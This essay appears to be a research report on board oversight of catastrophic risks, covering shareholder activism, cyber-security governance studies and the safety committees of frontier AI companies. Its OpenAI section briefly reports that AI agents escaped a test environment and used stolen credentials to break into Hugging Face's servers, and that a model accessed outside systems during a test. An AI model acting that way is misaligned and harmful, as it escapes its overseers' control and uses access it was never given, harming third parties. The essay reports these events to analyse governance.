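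Most of these proposals lose. Flammer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that social and environmental proposals received 13.5% of the vote on average, so companies that respond probably don't do so because a proposal won. A large vote can still force a reversal. In 2017, ExxonMobil opposed a proposal asking it to disclose how climate change could hurt its business. More than 60% of the vote went against the company, and it agreed to the disclosure later that year.

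The study is better evidence about companies than about boards. CDP asks how a company manages each risk, so a shareholder proposal may lead someone there to think about what Ocasio calls answers as well as issues. But that person may be a manager rather than a director, and the researchers did not test whether companies became safer. In an article for the Principles for Responsible Investment, a network of investors, Flammer wrote that compulsory disclosure would probably do more than shareholder pressure to improve what companies reveal. She suggested that long-term investors pursue both.

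### Three seats at ExxonMobil

ExxonMobil's shareholders went further in 2021. Engine No. 1, an investment fund that owned only 0.02% of the company, launched in December 2020 and wrote to the board that month. CHEManager's *Activist Investor Wins Seats on ExxonMobil Board* (2021) describes the fund's complaint that Exxon had no credible strategy for a world that used less carbon. The fund nominated four directors in January.

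The fund had a strong financial argument, because Exxon had earned poor returns for a decade. The company planned to spend $3 billion over five years on hydrogen and carbon capture, 2.4% of its planned capital spending, according to NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021). Before 2021, Exxon had not let shareholders meet its independent directors, so investors who worried about the company's future could talk only to its managers.

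On 26 May 2021 shareholders elected three of the fund's candidates to the 12-member board. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, each backed some of them (Hunter 2026, *SEC's Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers*). Aeisha Mastagni of CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, called the meeting "the perfect storm" in Sustainable Investor's *Exxon Exits*.

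The new directors did not turn Exxon away from oil. Three years later, NYU Stern's *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024) described the company as increasing its commitment to fossil fuels. In October 2023, Exxon had agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion, 20 times what it had planned to spend on hydrogen and carbon capture over five years.

There are at least two explanations for this. The three new directors could raise a subject at every meeting, but the other nine could outvote them. The new directors may also have agreed with the strategy. Engine No. 1 had campaigned for long-term value, and oil became much more profitable after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so a director who cared about value could reasonably have voted to produce more oil. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what the directors said.

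In either case, the contest changed the board's membership within six months, much faster than a lawsuit. Its effect on Exxon's decisions is much less clear. Climate change may also be a poor analogy for a sudden disaster, because burning Exxon's oil mainly harms other people, whereas a refinery explosion would also cost its shareholders a great deal. The new directors might have had more success asking for safer refineries.

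### The fund managers step back

The large fund managers have since withdrawn much of their support for proposals of this kind. BlackRock says it backed 47% of environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2021, 7% in the year to June 2023 and 4% the year after. Vanguard supported none of about 400 such proposals, according to its 2024 report on its US votes. The managers said that many proposals had become too prescriptive, or asked for things companies were already doing. But Republican politicians were also accusing them of using other people's savings to pursue political aims. Public votes can't show how much each reason mattered.

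Investors also filed fewer proposals. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) counts 182 environmental proposals at US companies in 2024, 138 in 2025 and 97 in 2026. None that went to a vote in the last two years won a majority.

The SEC has also made private talks riskier. An investor with more than 5% of a company can file a short form if it is passive, meaning it doesn't aim to influence who controls the company. In February 2025 the SEC's staff revised its guidance, making it unclear whether a fund that presses managers for changes can still use the short form. Zepralka and colleagues report that many passive funds changed how they talk to companies as a result. An index fund manager might have to file the longer form for hundreds of companies, which would cost more than staying silent.

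In October 2026 the SEC decided not to bring charges after investigating a climate group's actions before the vote at Exxon's 2021 meeting (Prentice and Kerber, 2026, *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group*). Its report did warn BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, and Almazora (2026), in *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign*, describes the warning as a risk to their passive status. Kusnetz (2026), in *SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil*, notes that the investigation also covered state pension funds and sees it as part of a wider campaign against investor activism on climate.

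Investors' attention to a danger can therefore fade, as a board's can. Fich and Xu's hurricane study had already suggested that fund managers' votes depend partly on what has happened near their offices. Since 2023 their votes have also shifted with politics, which changes faster than the climate.

Investors remain more willing to support changes to how a board works. Average support for shareholder proposals on all subjects rose to 27.9% in 2026, even as companies received fewer of them, according to figures from the voting-services firm Broadridge cited in Randall (2026), *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*. Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026) reports that governance proposals drew the most support and that many asked for an independent chair. Proposals for an independent chair rarely win a majority. But directors monitor less when the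 chief executive chairs the board, so a successful one might do more to make a board attend to a neglected risk than a proposal about the risk itself.

### After breaches and accidents

Votes against directors are more direct than shareholder proposals, because a director can lose a seat. The best-known attempt after a data breach was at Target in 2014, when ISS advised shareholders to vote against seven of the company's ten directors. ISS argued that two board committees had failed to manage the risk, but shareholders re-elected all ten directors.

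Even a failed investor campaign may embarrass directors into paying attention. However, after an attack, companies often make a committee responsible for overseeing risk, and Target's directors were already facing lawsuits, investigations and a large fall in profit. No study of cyber security or product safety seems to have separated the effect of a protest vote from these other pressures.

Investors removed directors at Norfolk Southern, an American railway, after one of its trains derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023 and released toxic chemicals. The investment firm Ancora campaigned against the board, and in May 2024 shareholders elected three of its candidates and voted out the chair. But Ancora also complained that the railway was less profitable than its rivals. Shareholders may have wanted safer trains or higher profit margins, and cutting costs to raise margins could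 make it harder to improve safety. As at Exxon, the investors who challenged the board won votes by making a financial case.

Both campaigns also came after the harm. ISS recommends voting against directors for failures of risk oversight only in extraordinary circumstances, which in practice usually means after something has gone wrong.

### Proposals about AI

Shareholders have been asking technology companies about AI for several years. In December 2023, a proposal at Microsoft on AI and misinformation won 21% of the vote, according to Fortune (2024). The investment firm Arjuna Capital led similar proposals at Meta and Alphabet the next year. At Apple in February 2024, a request for a report on the company's use of AI won 37.5% (Sustainable Investor, *AI proposals ask tech giants to go beyond platitudes*).

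Support has since fallen, while the number of proposals has grown. The table's first row comes from Zepralka and colleagues, and the second from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proposals at US companies | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | 21.4% | 9.8% | 7.6% |

In 2026 the median shareholder proposal on AI at US companies won about 10% of the vote. The highest vote at the three companies was 18.4%, for a proposal asking Amazon to report on how AI and data centres would affect its climate targets. At Alphabet, a proposal to make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI won 3.7%. Glass Lewis interprets this as reluctance to overrule a board unless there is a clear problem and a sensible solution. Shareholders may also have worried about overloading audit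 committees, which already oversee general risk at most companies. The low vote therefore doesn't mean investors want no oversight of AI.

Few of these proposals concern rare catastrophes. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, Hong's review for ISS, lists subjects such as board oversight, child safety, privacy, water use, misinformation and jobs. Weapons development is the closest to a catastrophe. A board could answer nearly all of these proposals without discussing whether one of the company's models could help someone cause a pandemic.

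The proposals that lost may still have had some effect. The law firm Latham & Watkins writes in *Recent Developments for Directors* that several led companies to promise stronger AI oversight or better reporting, and that companies are changing their AI policies after talks with their largest investors. This is only the firm's impression, but it fits the finding that companies disclose more about climate after proposals that lose.

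Proxy advisers have so far tied votes on AI oversight mainly to harm that has already happened. Glass Lewis has said since its 2025 guidelines that it may recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders, but that it generally won't otherwise. ISS can apply its general policy on failures of risk oversight. Neither approach puts much pressure on directors of a company that has had no accident.

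Norway's sovereign wealth fund is closer to a universal owner, since it holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. In 2023 it published its expectation that boards take responsibility for how their companies develop and use AI, and in 2024 it backed the Apple proposal. Stating such expectations before an accident gives directors a reason to act sooner, but with 1.5% of the shares the fund needs the support of many other shareholders to win a vote.

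Proxy advisers' influence may also be shrinking. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers, and Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing a single set of house voting recommendations in 2027.

### Who may ask

Shareholders may soon lose the proposal process. For decades, a company that wanted to keep a proposal off its ballot asked the SEC's staff whether they agreed that it could. The staff stopped judging nearly all of these requests in November 2025 and stopped answering them on 14 August 2026. A company must still tell the SEC and the shareholder why it is excluding a proposal. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026) notes that six shareholders went to court over exclusions in the 2026 season.

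In the first year after SEC staff stopped reviewing requests to exclude shareholder proposals, companies overall did not exclude many more than before, which was a milder result than investors had feared. But Amazon kept all seven proposals it objected to off its 2026 ballot. In 2025, it had objected to 12, and four of them still went to a vote.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed abolishing the rule, arguing that it exceeds the agency's legal authority and intrudes on state law. State law and each company's own rules would then determine whether a shareholder could put a question on the ballot. Texas already lets listed companies require a shareholder to hold $1 million or 3% of the shares before making a proposal. Exxon was due to move its legal home there on 1 July 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *ExxonMobil To Complete Redomiciliation To Texas On July 1* (2026).

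McRitchie (2026), who campaigns for shareholder rights, writes in *Lobby Day* that comments closed on 20 November and the SEC could take a final vote before the 2027 season. He objects that the SEC estimated savings of $39.6 million a year from abolishing the rule but put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. The climate study suggests that these could be large. If a $20 billion company gained 0.9% after disclosing its climate risks, its shareholders would be $180 million better off, more than four times the estimated yearly saving across all companies. This assumes that the proposal caused the disclosure and the disclosure caused the gain, but even a small chance that both are true would matter at that scale.

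Some companies may keep the shareholder proposal process voluntarily. Microsoft agreed to preserve it through 2027 in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). But boards willing to hear from shareholders are probably not the ones that most need outside pressure.

### Founders, private owners and speed

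Some founders can outvote all other shareholders. Shares with ten votes each give Mark Zuckerberg about 61% of the votes at Meta and Alphabet's founders about 53% at Alphabet, though the founders own less than a fifth of the equity in each company. UAO Research (2026) points out that a universal owner can vote all its shares at such a company and still lose every contested item.

When founders control much of the vote, published results understate how unhappy other shareholders are. Every director at Meta won at least 82% of the vote in 2026, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026). If Zuckerberg voted for all of them, a director with 82% would have lost about half of everyone else's votes. At Alphabet, a proposal about the data used to train AI won 12.3%. If the founders voted against it, that would be roughly a quarter of the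 votes they don't control, so the proposal would have lost even without them.

Private companies have no public shareholder ballot, and control of frontier AI companies varies from one to another. Large investors can negotiate for board seats or regular safety reports when they invest, which would be well before any disaster. But if many investors are competing for a stake, one who insists on such terms may lose the deal to one who doesn't.

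Investors may also gain more from speed than from caution. Suppose that delaying a new model would cost its developer $500 million and cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The delay would save society $1 billion in expected damage. If the developer is worth $50 billion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, so the delay would save them only $50 million and they should oppose it. If $600 billion of the damage would fall on listed companies, the delay would save those companies $600 million, so a fund that owns shares in all of them (a universal owner) should narrowly favour it. But the fund also owns the chipmakers, cloud providers and customers that would earn less during the delay. If they lost another $300 million together, the fund should oppose the delay too, although society would still gain $200 million.

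A universal owner with shares in several competing developers loses little when customers move from one to another, so it has less reason than other investors to fear that a careful company will fall behind. It would do best by asking all of them to take the same precaution at once, but that would look much like the coordinated campaign at Exxon that the SEC has just warned fund managers about.

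## When does attention become effective oversight?

An accident, a rule or an angry investor can put a danger on a board's agenda, but directors may then hear about it every quarter without checking anything. This is symbolic oversight, whereas substantive oversight can find problems and change decisions. Some boards may practice symbolic oversight only to satisfy outsiders, but *Inexpert Supervision*, a field study of how boards oversee cyber security, found that directors can be sincere and work hard and still check very little.

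### What directors ask

The researchers held 41 interviews with 38 people. Twenty were directors, five of whom had managed cyber security themselves. The rest were 11 executives in charge of security at their companies and seven senior consultants who advise boards.

The boards received reports from their security chiefs, at intervals ranging from two months to a year. Directors then asked questions, whether or not they knew the subject. Most of the experts said that non-experts asked fewer or more basic questions, typically "How are we doing?" or, after a breach in the news, whether the same thing could happen to their company. One expert director said non-experts relied on lists from professional associations without fully understanding the questions.

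Anyone can look up a good first question, but one consultant said that the questions that matter are the second to the fifth, because they depend on the answers to earlier ones. Suppose the electricity company's directors ask whether line inspections are on schedule, and hear that 96% are. A director who has run a power network might ask where the other 4% are, since the lines that are hardest to reach may also run through the driest forest, while a director without that experience may thank the chief engineer and move on. An expert director used the phrase "a dialogue of the deaf" for security briefings at which the board nods and thanks the security chief but has understood nothing.

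The interviews also fit the evidence that accidents attract attention only briefly. Several security chiefs got more questions after well-publicised breaches, and some interviewees said this interest faded. Several experts said interest stayed fairly constant among directors who knew the subject.

### Learning from the person they oversee

Directors who don't understand security usually learn about it from the security chief. Nearly all the security chiefs in the study described efforts to train their boards. They also told directors what a good security programme looks like, how advanced the company's defences should be and why some breaches were inevitable. One gave the board a list of questions to ask at its meetings with the security chief.

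Researchers call it circular governance when the person under review sets the standard for the review. Training a director also takes time. One non-expert director met the company's security and technology chiefs every two months to examine security in depth. The technology chief described these meetings as three to four hours of training for the director that did not immediately improve the company's defences.

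Earlier research attributed this kind of deference to chief executives' power or their friendships with directors. Neither explanation fits security chiefs well, since they usually rank two or more levels below the chief executive. The directors deferred because they knew less. Appointing a chair who is not the chief executive might therefore do little to help a board understand a technical danger.

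Dependence on the security chief matters most when the news is bad. One security chief said that a former boss had always wanted the board to see performance "in the best possible light", although the work was going less smoothly than they told the directors. Of the 16 security executives and consultants who gave a view, 12 were concerned about this kind of filtering, as were four of the five expert directors, but fewer than half of the non-expert directors were. One of them compared security chiefs to internal auditors, who have no wish to hide things.

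In a follow-up survey, another 33 security chiefs gave a median estimate that 40% of their peers filtered reports to make themselves or their bosses look better. This is weak evidence of how common filtering is, because only 2% of those invited responded and they were estimating what other people did.

### Why they don't see the problem

Non-expert directors mostly thought that they were doing the job properly, as the researchers' count of opinions shows.

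| | Non-expert directors | Expert directors | Security executives and consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise substantially affects directors' questions | 3 of 13 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 13 |
| Boards need expertise to oversee cyber security effectively | 5 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |

The non-experts were confident because they had long business experience, could hire consultants, and were doing what regulators and professional bodies recommend. One of them invited the company's security chief to join the interview. Asked whether an expert on the board would improve oversight, the director answered, "I don't see how it would." The security chief disagreed and said that oversight would become more structured and go deeper.

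The researchers argue that stronger incentives won't help much if directors already believe they are checking properly. This is a problem for most of the triggers in the earlier sections. A director who fears a lawsuit or a hostile vote may try harder, but a non-expert could do so by attending more training sessions and asking more questions from the list. The researchers inferred their argument from the interviews and did not test it.

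Directors are partly aware of the weakness. *Inexpert Supervision* cites a survey of 577 directors of US public companies, who rated their boards less effective at cyber security than at any of 18 other responsibilities. But a director who ranks cyber security last can still think the board is good enough at it.

Few boards have a cybersecurity expert who could correct them. An analysis that the researchers cite found such experts on 12% of S&P 500 boards. In the random sample of 1,000 companies described earlier, fewer than 15% had one, though all disclosed a financial expert. That sample dates from 2019, and companies have since claimed to have many more directors with cyber expertise.

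Interviews can show how oversight fails, but not how often it fails or how much harm follows. The five expert directors had an obvious interest in saying that expertise matters. The executives' agreement is more persuasive because an expert on the board makes their own work harder to defend, although a security chief might also want an ally there. The researchers found some interviewees through others, so the group may tend to think alike. They also didn't compare the number of breaches at companies with and without expert directors.

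### Risk committees and breaches

Committees are easier to measure than the quality of directors' questions, so researchers have been able to compare them with breaches at thousands of companies. Kamiya and colleagues, whose study of what boards do after cyber attacks appeared earlier, also examined which companies hackers breach. They counted a board as having a risk committee if any of its committees had the word "risk" in its name. In a given year between 2005 and 2017, outsiders stole personal information in attacks on about 0.47% of the companies in their sample.

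Attacked companies were more likely than others to have a risk committee, mainly because of the financial companies in the sample. But in an analysis of 40,442 yearly observations that allowed for industry, size, profitability and other differences, companies with a risk committee were less likely to suffer an attack. Board size, the number of outside directors and whether the chief executive chaired the board made no significant difference.

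The estimated effect is suspiciously large. For a company with the average 0.47% chance of an attack, it implies that having a risk committee is associated with a chance of about 0.13%. A committee that meets a few times a year and considers many other risks is unlikely to prevent nearly three-quarters of successful attacks. More likely, companies that set up such committees also manage risk more carefully in ways the data don't capture.

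Share prices also fell further after an attack when neither the board nor a committee had an explicit duty to monitor risk across the firm. Kamiya and colleagues found a difference of about 4 percentage points in 149 cases, though the result was only marginally significant. It may also reflect what investors assumed about the company, since they could not see how well the board had done its job.

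Akey and colleagues found no association between risk committees and attacks, according to *Governance of cyber security*, a review for Macquarie University by McGrath, Sheedy and Yu (2022). Akey's team and Kamiya's used the same public database but studied different kinds of breach. *Hacking Corporate Reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2024) used 287 breaches from 1999 to 2015, including some caused by insiders, such as the theft of staff records by a disgruntled Coca-Cola employee. Kamiya and colleagues excluded insiders and lost laptops. Risk committees might help against hackers but not against careless or angry employees, or the apparent benefit could depend on which breaches a researcher counts. We can't tell from these two results alone which explanation is right.

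### When more reports are good news

Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017), in *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, studied S&P 1500 companies from 2005 to 2013, with 9,633 yearly observations and 127 reported breaches. After controlling for size, industry and finances, companies whose boards had a technology committee had nearly three times the odds of reporting a breach, though the committees may not have caused the difference.

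The researchers had predicted this result, because a company that gets better at detecting breaches can report more of them without suffering more. A technology committee might press managers to buy better monitoring software or to disclose breaches they would rather keep quiet.

However, Haislip and colleagues also found fewer reported breaches at companies whose chief financial officer had expertise in information technology, and took this as a sign that the officers prevented breaches. They therefore treated more reported breaches as success for a committee but fewer as success for a finance chief. They had explained beforehand why the two roles should differ, but a count of reported breaches can't show whether they were right. They acknowledged that companies with technology committees might simply suffer more breaches. Companies may also set up such committees because of an earlier attack,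 as they often do with risk committees.

The samples are also small. Companies had a technology committee in only 230 of the yearly observations, and the study's averages imply that these included about five of the 127 breaches. They would have included three at the rate for other companies. At the usual rate, the 40 or so observations with both a technology committee and a technically expert chief executive or finance chief would contain less than one breach, so finding none is weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that the combination worked.

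The time a company takes to discover a breach would be a better test than the number of reports, because a shorter delay is an improvement whether reports rise or fall. For 40 attacks with known dates, Kamiya and colleagues found a median of 14.5 days between breach and discovery, and an average of 47.2 days. Share prices fell further when discovery took longer. If technology committees improve detection, companies that have them should discover breaches sooner.

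### Recalls of medical products

*The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) measures a delay of this kind in 4,271 recalls between 2002 and 2013 at 92 companies that sold drugs, medical devices and similar products. For each recall, the paper counts the days from when the company first learned of the defect to when it started the recall. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls by severity, from class 1 for life-threatening defects, such as a faulty heart stent, to class 3 for minor ones.

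Boards with women announced the most serious recalls 28 days, or 35%, sooner than all-male boards, according to Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*. This implies that all-male boards took about 80 days. However, these recalls came sooner only when boards had at least two women, according to *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* (Post, Ketchen and colleagues, 2020).

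Boards with more women also recalled more products with minor defects. Women made up 14% of the average board, and a one-standard-deviation increase in their share went with 30% more of these recalls, about three extra per company over the study period, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study. As with breaches, a larger number could mean worse products or greater care. The researchers favoured the second explanation, because companies can more easily avoid recalling products with minor defects and because their analysis controlled for product quality. The faster response to serious defects supports this reading, since patients benefit when a company withdraws a dangerous product sooner.

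The researchers compared each company with itself as its board changed, so a company's lasting habits can't explain the result. But a company that appoints a second woman may also be changing in other ways, for example by hiring a stricter head of quality. The researchers used several other methods to address this, including an instrument and a test for reverse causality. They still could not observe whether directors discussed a recall or what they said about it.

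In Lehigh University's *A lifesaving reason to have more women on boards*, Post hypothesized that boards with more women might insist on stricter compliance with FDA rules, be more averse to harming customers, or respond to a wider range of people. The result might also have less to do with sex than with having several directors who see a decision differently from the rest.

### The argument over expert directors

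A board that lacks knowledge can appoint a director who has it, but many people in business dislike the idea. When the SEC proposed that companies disclose directors' cyber expertise, letters against the proposal outnumbered letters in favour by nearly two to one, according to *Inexpert Supervision*. Opponents worry that a specialist would use up a seat and contribute little on other subjects, and that other directors would stop thinking about the danger because someone else is responsible for it.

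There is some evidence that directors defer to expert colleagues. *Inexpert Supervision* describes a 2024 study of audit committees by Couchoux, in which members with less financial knowledge tended to choose a more symbolic role and leave stricter monitoring to the experts. This may be a sensible division of labour on those committees, because every member could read accounts and at least one was an expert. But on a board with one security expert, nobody else may be able to tell when the expert is wrong.

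Two non-expert directors described serving with an expert. One said everyone still asked questions, and the expert's were no different from the others'. The other thought his colleague's questions were a little better, because he "knows where some of the stumps are underneath the water". Neither had stopped paying attention, but two people's impressions are weak evidence.

The argument about deference also applies to boards without an expert, whose directors already defer to the security chief. An expert director can be wrong or out of date, but has less to gain than the security chief from making the company's security look good.

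Nobody seems to have measured whether an expert narrows a board's discussion. One expert director said that board members tend to speak more about the areas they know, so adding a security specialist might leave less time for discussing other dangers. A security chief in the study also thought that expert directors could become too involved and make more work for the security team. The expertise may also be the wrong kind. One expert director insisted that cyber security is its own discipline, with a different mindset from the rest of information technology.

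There is somewhat more evidence that expertise helps. One director in the study, who was also the technology chief of another company, proposed an independent review of the company's security. When the other directors asked what the worry was, the director replied, "I don't know what to be worried about if I don't know." The security chief later said that without this intervention the company would not have had the review, and probably would not have started measuring how mature its defences were.

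Studies with larger samples had similar but less clear results. According to McGrath and colleagues, Ashraf found that after a breach at another company, unbreached companies improved their risk governance more if their boards had cyber expertise. Expertise may therefore affect how much a board learns from other companies' breaches. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* also linked IT experts on boards to fewer attacks of some kinds, but not to fewer attacks in total.

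In *Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches*, Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018) found that companies whose boards were smaller and had more financial expertise were less likely to suffer a breach. Directors could cite this as evidence that broad experience is enough, but financial expertise doesn't itself keep hackers out. These boards may have been better at supervising managers in general, or they may have belonged to better-run companies. Kamiya and colleagues found no significant effect of board size on attacks by outsiders, which is another reason for caution.

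The recall study suggests that directors might ignore a lone expert rather than defer to one. It draws on earlier work suggesting that one woman's voice may not be enough to shape decisions that are risky for the company. Findings about sex may not apply to expertise, and the director who proposed the security review did persuade the board. Still, a board could reduce both risks by having two directors who understand the danger.

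### What checking looks like

Symbolic and substantive oversight can look the same from outside, because both kinds of board receive regular reports, ask questions and hire consultants. The difference lies partly in who decides what the directors see. One security chief said that the company's technology chief refused to show the board measures that made security spending look inefficient. If directors choose the measures themselves and expect to see them every quarter, managers can't easily drop one when the results are bad.

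The choice of outside reviewer matters for the same reason. The same security chief had steered the board towards a particular kind of audit because the directors "didn't know what they were asking for". Several experts warned that boards that depend on consultants may be outsourcing their oversight, since non-expert directors have trouble deciding what kind of review they need and judging the work. In the review the expert director proposed, by contrast, the request came from the board and concerned weaknesses that nobody had yet reported.

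Substantive oversight should also result in changes. The review led the security team to measure its defences differently and to plan improvements. Boeing's directors heard for two years that workers were stamping incorrectly, but the problem did not improve. If a board reads that a problem is steady, it can set a date by which the problem should have shrunk and decide in advance what will happen if it has not.

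Some checks need little technical knowledge. Suppose the electricity company's managers report that 2% of its poles need urgent repair. The directors could pay independent engineers to inspect 200 poles chosen at random. If the managers are right, the engineers should find about four bad poles, and they would find more than ten in fewer than one sample in 300. If the engineers find 18, the directors learn that the lines are in worse condition than they thought and that they can't rely on the managers' reports.

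Inspecting a sample of poles works because engineers agree on what a bad pole looks like and the company has thousands to choose from. Directors could not order the same check for a danger that has no agreed warning signs. They would need a board member who could judge whether a proposed test would reveal anything and who had not helped design it.

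## How do the boards of frontier AI companies oversee catastrophic risk today?

No agreed test shows whether an AI model could escape its developers' control or help someone cause a pandemic. The boards of frontier AI companies therefore depend on what their staff report and on having a director who can judge it. At each company someone, usually an executive, can hold back a new model. Among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, only OpenAI has publicly given that power to a board safety committee.

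### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation still controls the business that builds and sells its models. Since October 2025 that business, OpenAI Group, has been a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Foundation and the Group have separate boards, but most directors sit on both.

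The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. When OpenAI announced it in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024), its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. Altman left that September, and the committee gained the power to hold back launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were the chief executive of Quora, a retired US Army general and a former general counsel of Sony.

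OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets out the steps a model goes through before the board's safety committee considers it. Staff test whether the model has dangerous capabilities, for example in biology or cyber security. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the results and recommends safeguards. Senior executives accept or reject the recommendations, and the committee oversees their decisions. The committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. In a progress report for the 2025 AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

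The committee can stop a release, but the framework doesn't require it to approve one. OpenAI's directors could meet the framework's terms by listening to a briefing and raising no objection, whereas the directors of a New York bank must confirm that the cyber security budget is adequate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that executives can also act without the advisory group. The committee might therefore have to judge a decision that the company's specialists had not reviewed.

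### Conditions from two attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI needed those of California and Delaware not to oppose its change of structure in 2025. This gave them unusual influence over how its board works. After year-long reviews, they agreed to the change on conditions. Fortune (2025) describes the main one as a promise to put safety and security before financial considerations. Kolter must sit on the Foundation's board but not the Group's, though he can attend all of the Group's board meetings and see the information its directors receive about AI safety.

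Delaware's conditions go further than the *Preparedness Framework*. They let the committee halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. They also require the Group's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. Under this condition, directors should approve the $2 billion precaution from the earlier example, even though shareholders would lose money on it.

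Most of these directors must also keep the Group solvent and its investors willing to pay for more computers, and outsiders can't see how they balance these duties with safety. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but he declined to say whether it had ever held back a release, because its proceedings are confidential. If a company never mentions a delay, its committee may never have needed to use its power, may have used it quietly, or may have failed to use it when it should have.

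### What changed at OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Calcalist's summary of the newspaper's report says existing groups took over parts of the work, such as cyber security and biological risks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the aim was to integrate safety more closely with model development.

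These reports concern employees, and the board's committee did not change as a result. But a reorganisation like this could affect what directors hear. Specialists who work alongside a model's developers may notice problems earlier, but they may also find it harder than a separate team would to tell the board that their colleagues' model should be delayed.

The committee gained a member in September, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) until 2021 and later worked on testing models for the US government. He is a non-voting observer on the Group's board. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was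 on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second director who understands the technology, which makes it less likely that one expert will be ignored or left to do all the checking. Two experts can also disagree with each other as well as with management. The drawback for the public is that Christiano, who kept his government post, will withdraw there from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

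The OpenAI Foundation made the appointment because it faced a deadline. Delaware's conditions gave it a year, until late October 2026, to have at least two directors who did not sit on the Group's board, and until September Kolter seems to have been the only one. The Foundation links the appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general. Attacks on other companies have prompted new risk committees, and the summer's events, including the Hugging Face break-in, may have influenced whom the Foundation chose.

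OpenAI also responded to the danger in August by pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It said an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cyber security test, and it was preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A costly decision like the pause could be evidence of substantive oversight, but there seems to be no public account of whether the committee asked for it, approved it or heard about it afterwards. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by the time Christiano joined.

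### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. Unlike most companies, it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, and Anthropic designed that number to grow in stages to a majority of the board. A large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Christiano was one of the first trustees, before he joined the government in 2024.

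Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than the board or the trust, decide whether to release a model. They base the decision on a report about what the model can do and another about the safeguards. The board and the trust receive both reports, and the trust receives them before the model is deployed, as Stelling and colleagues note. The board also approves changes to the policy, after consulting the trust.

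The trustees therefore know about a risky release in time to object, but the policy gives them no way to stop it. If executives ignored them, the trustees could elect different directors, who could replace the chief executive. Investors took six months to use a similar power at ExxonMobil. Millions of people may be using a new model long before that. The trust is better suited to correcting problems that develop slowly at a company than to preventing one bad launch.

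The 2025 policy also lets staff raise concerns without going through the executives. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer's conduct can go to one or more directors.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other companies' safety frameworks contain much less about directors. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose board also oversees search, advertising, cloud computing and driverless cars. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. The company has described internal councils that review safety, but their members are executives and staff.

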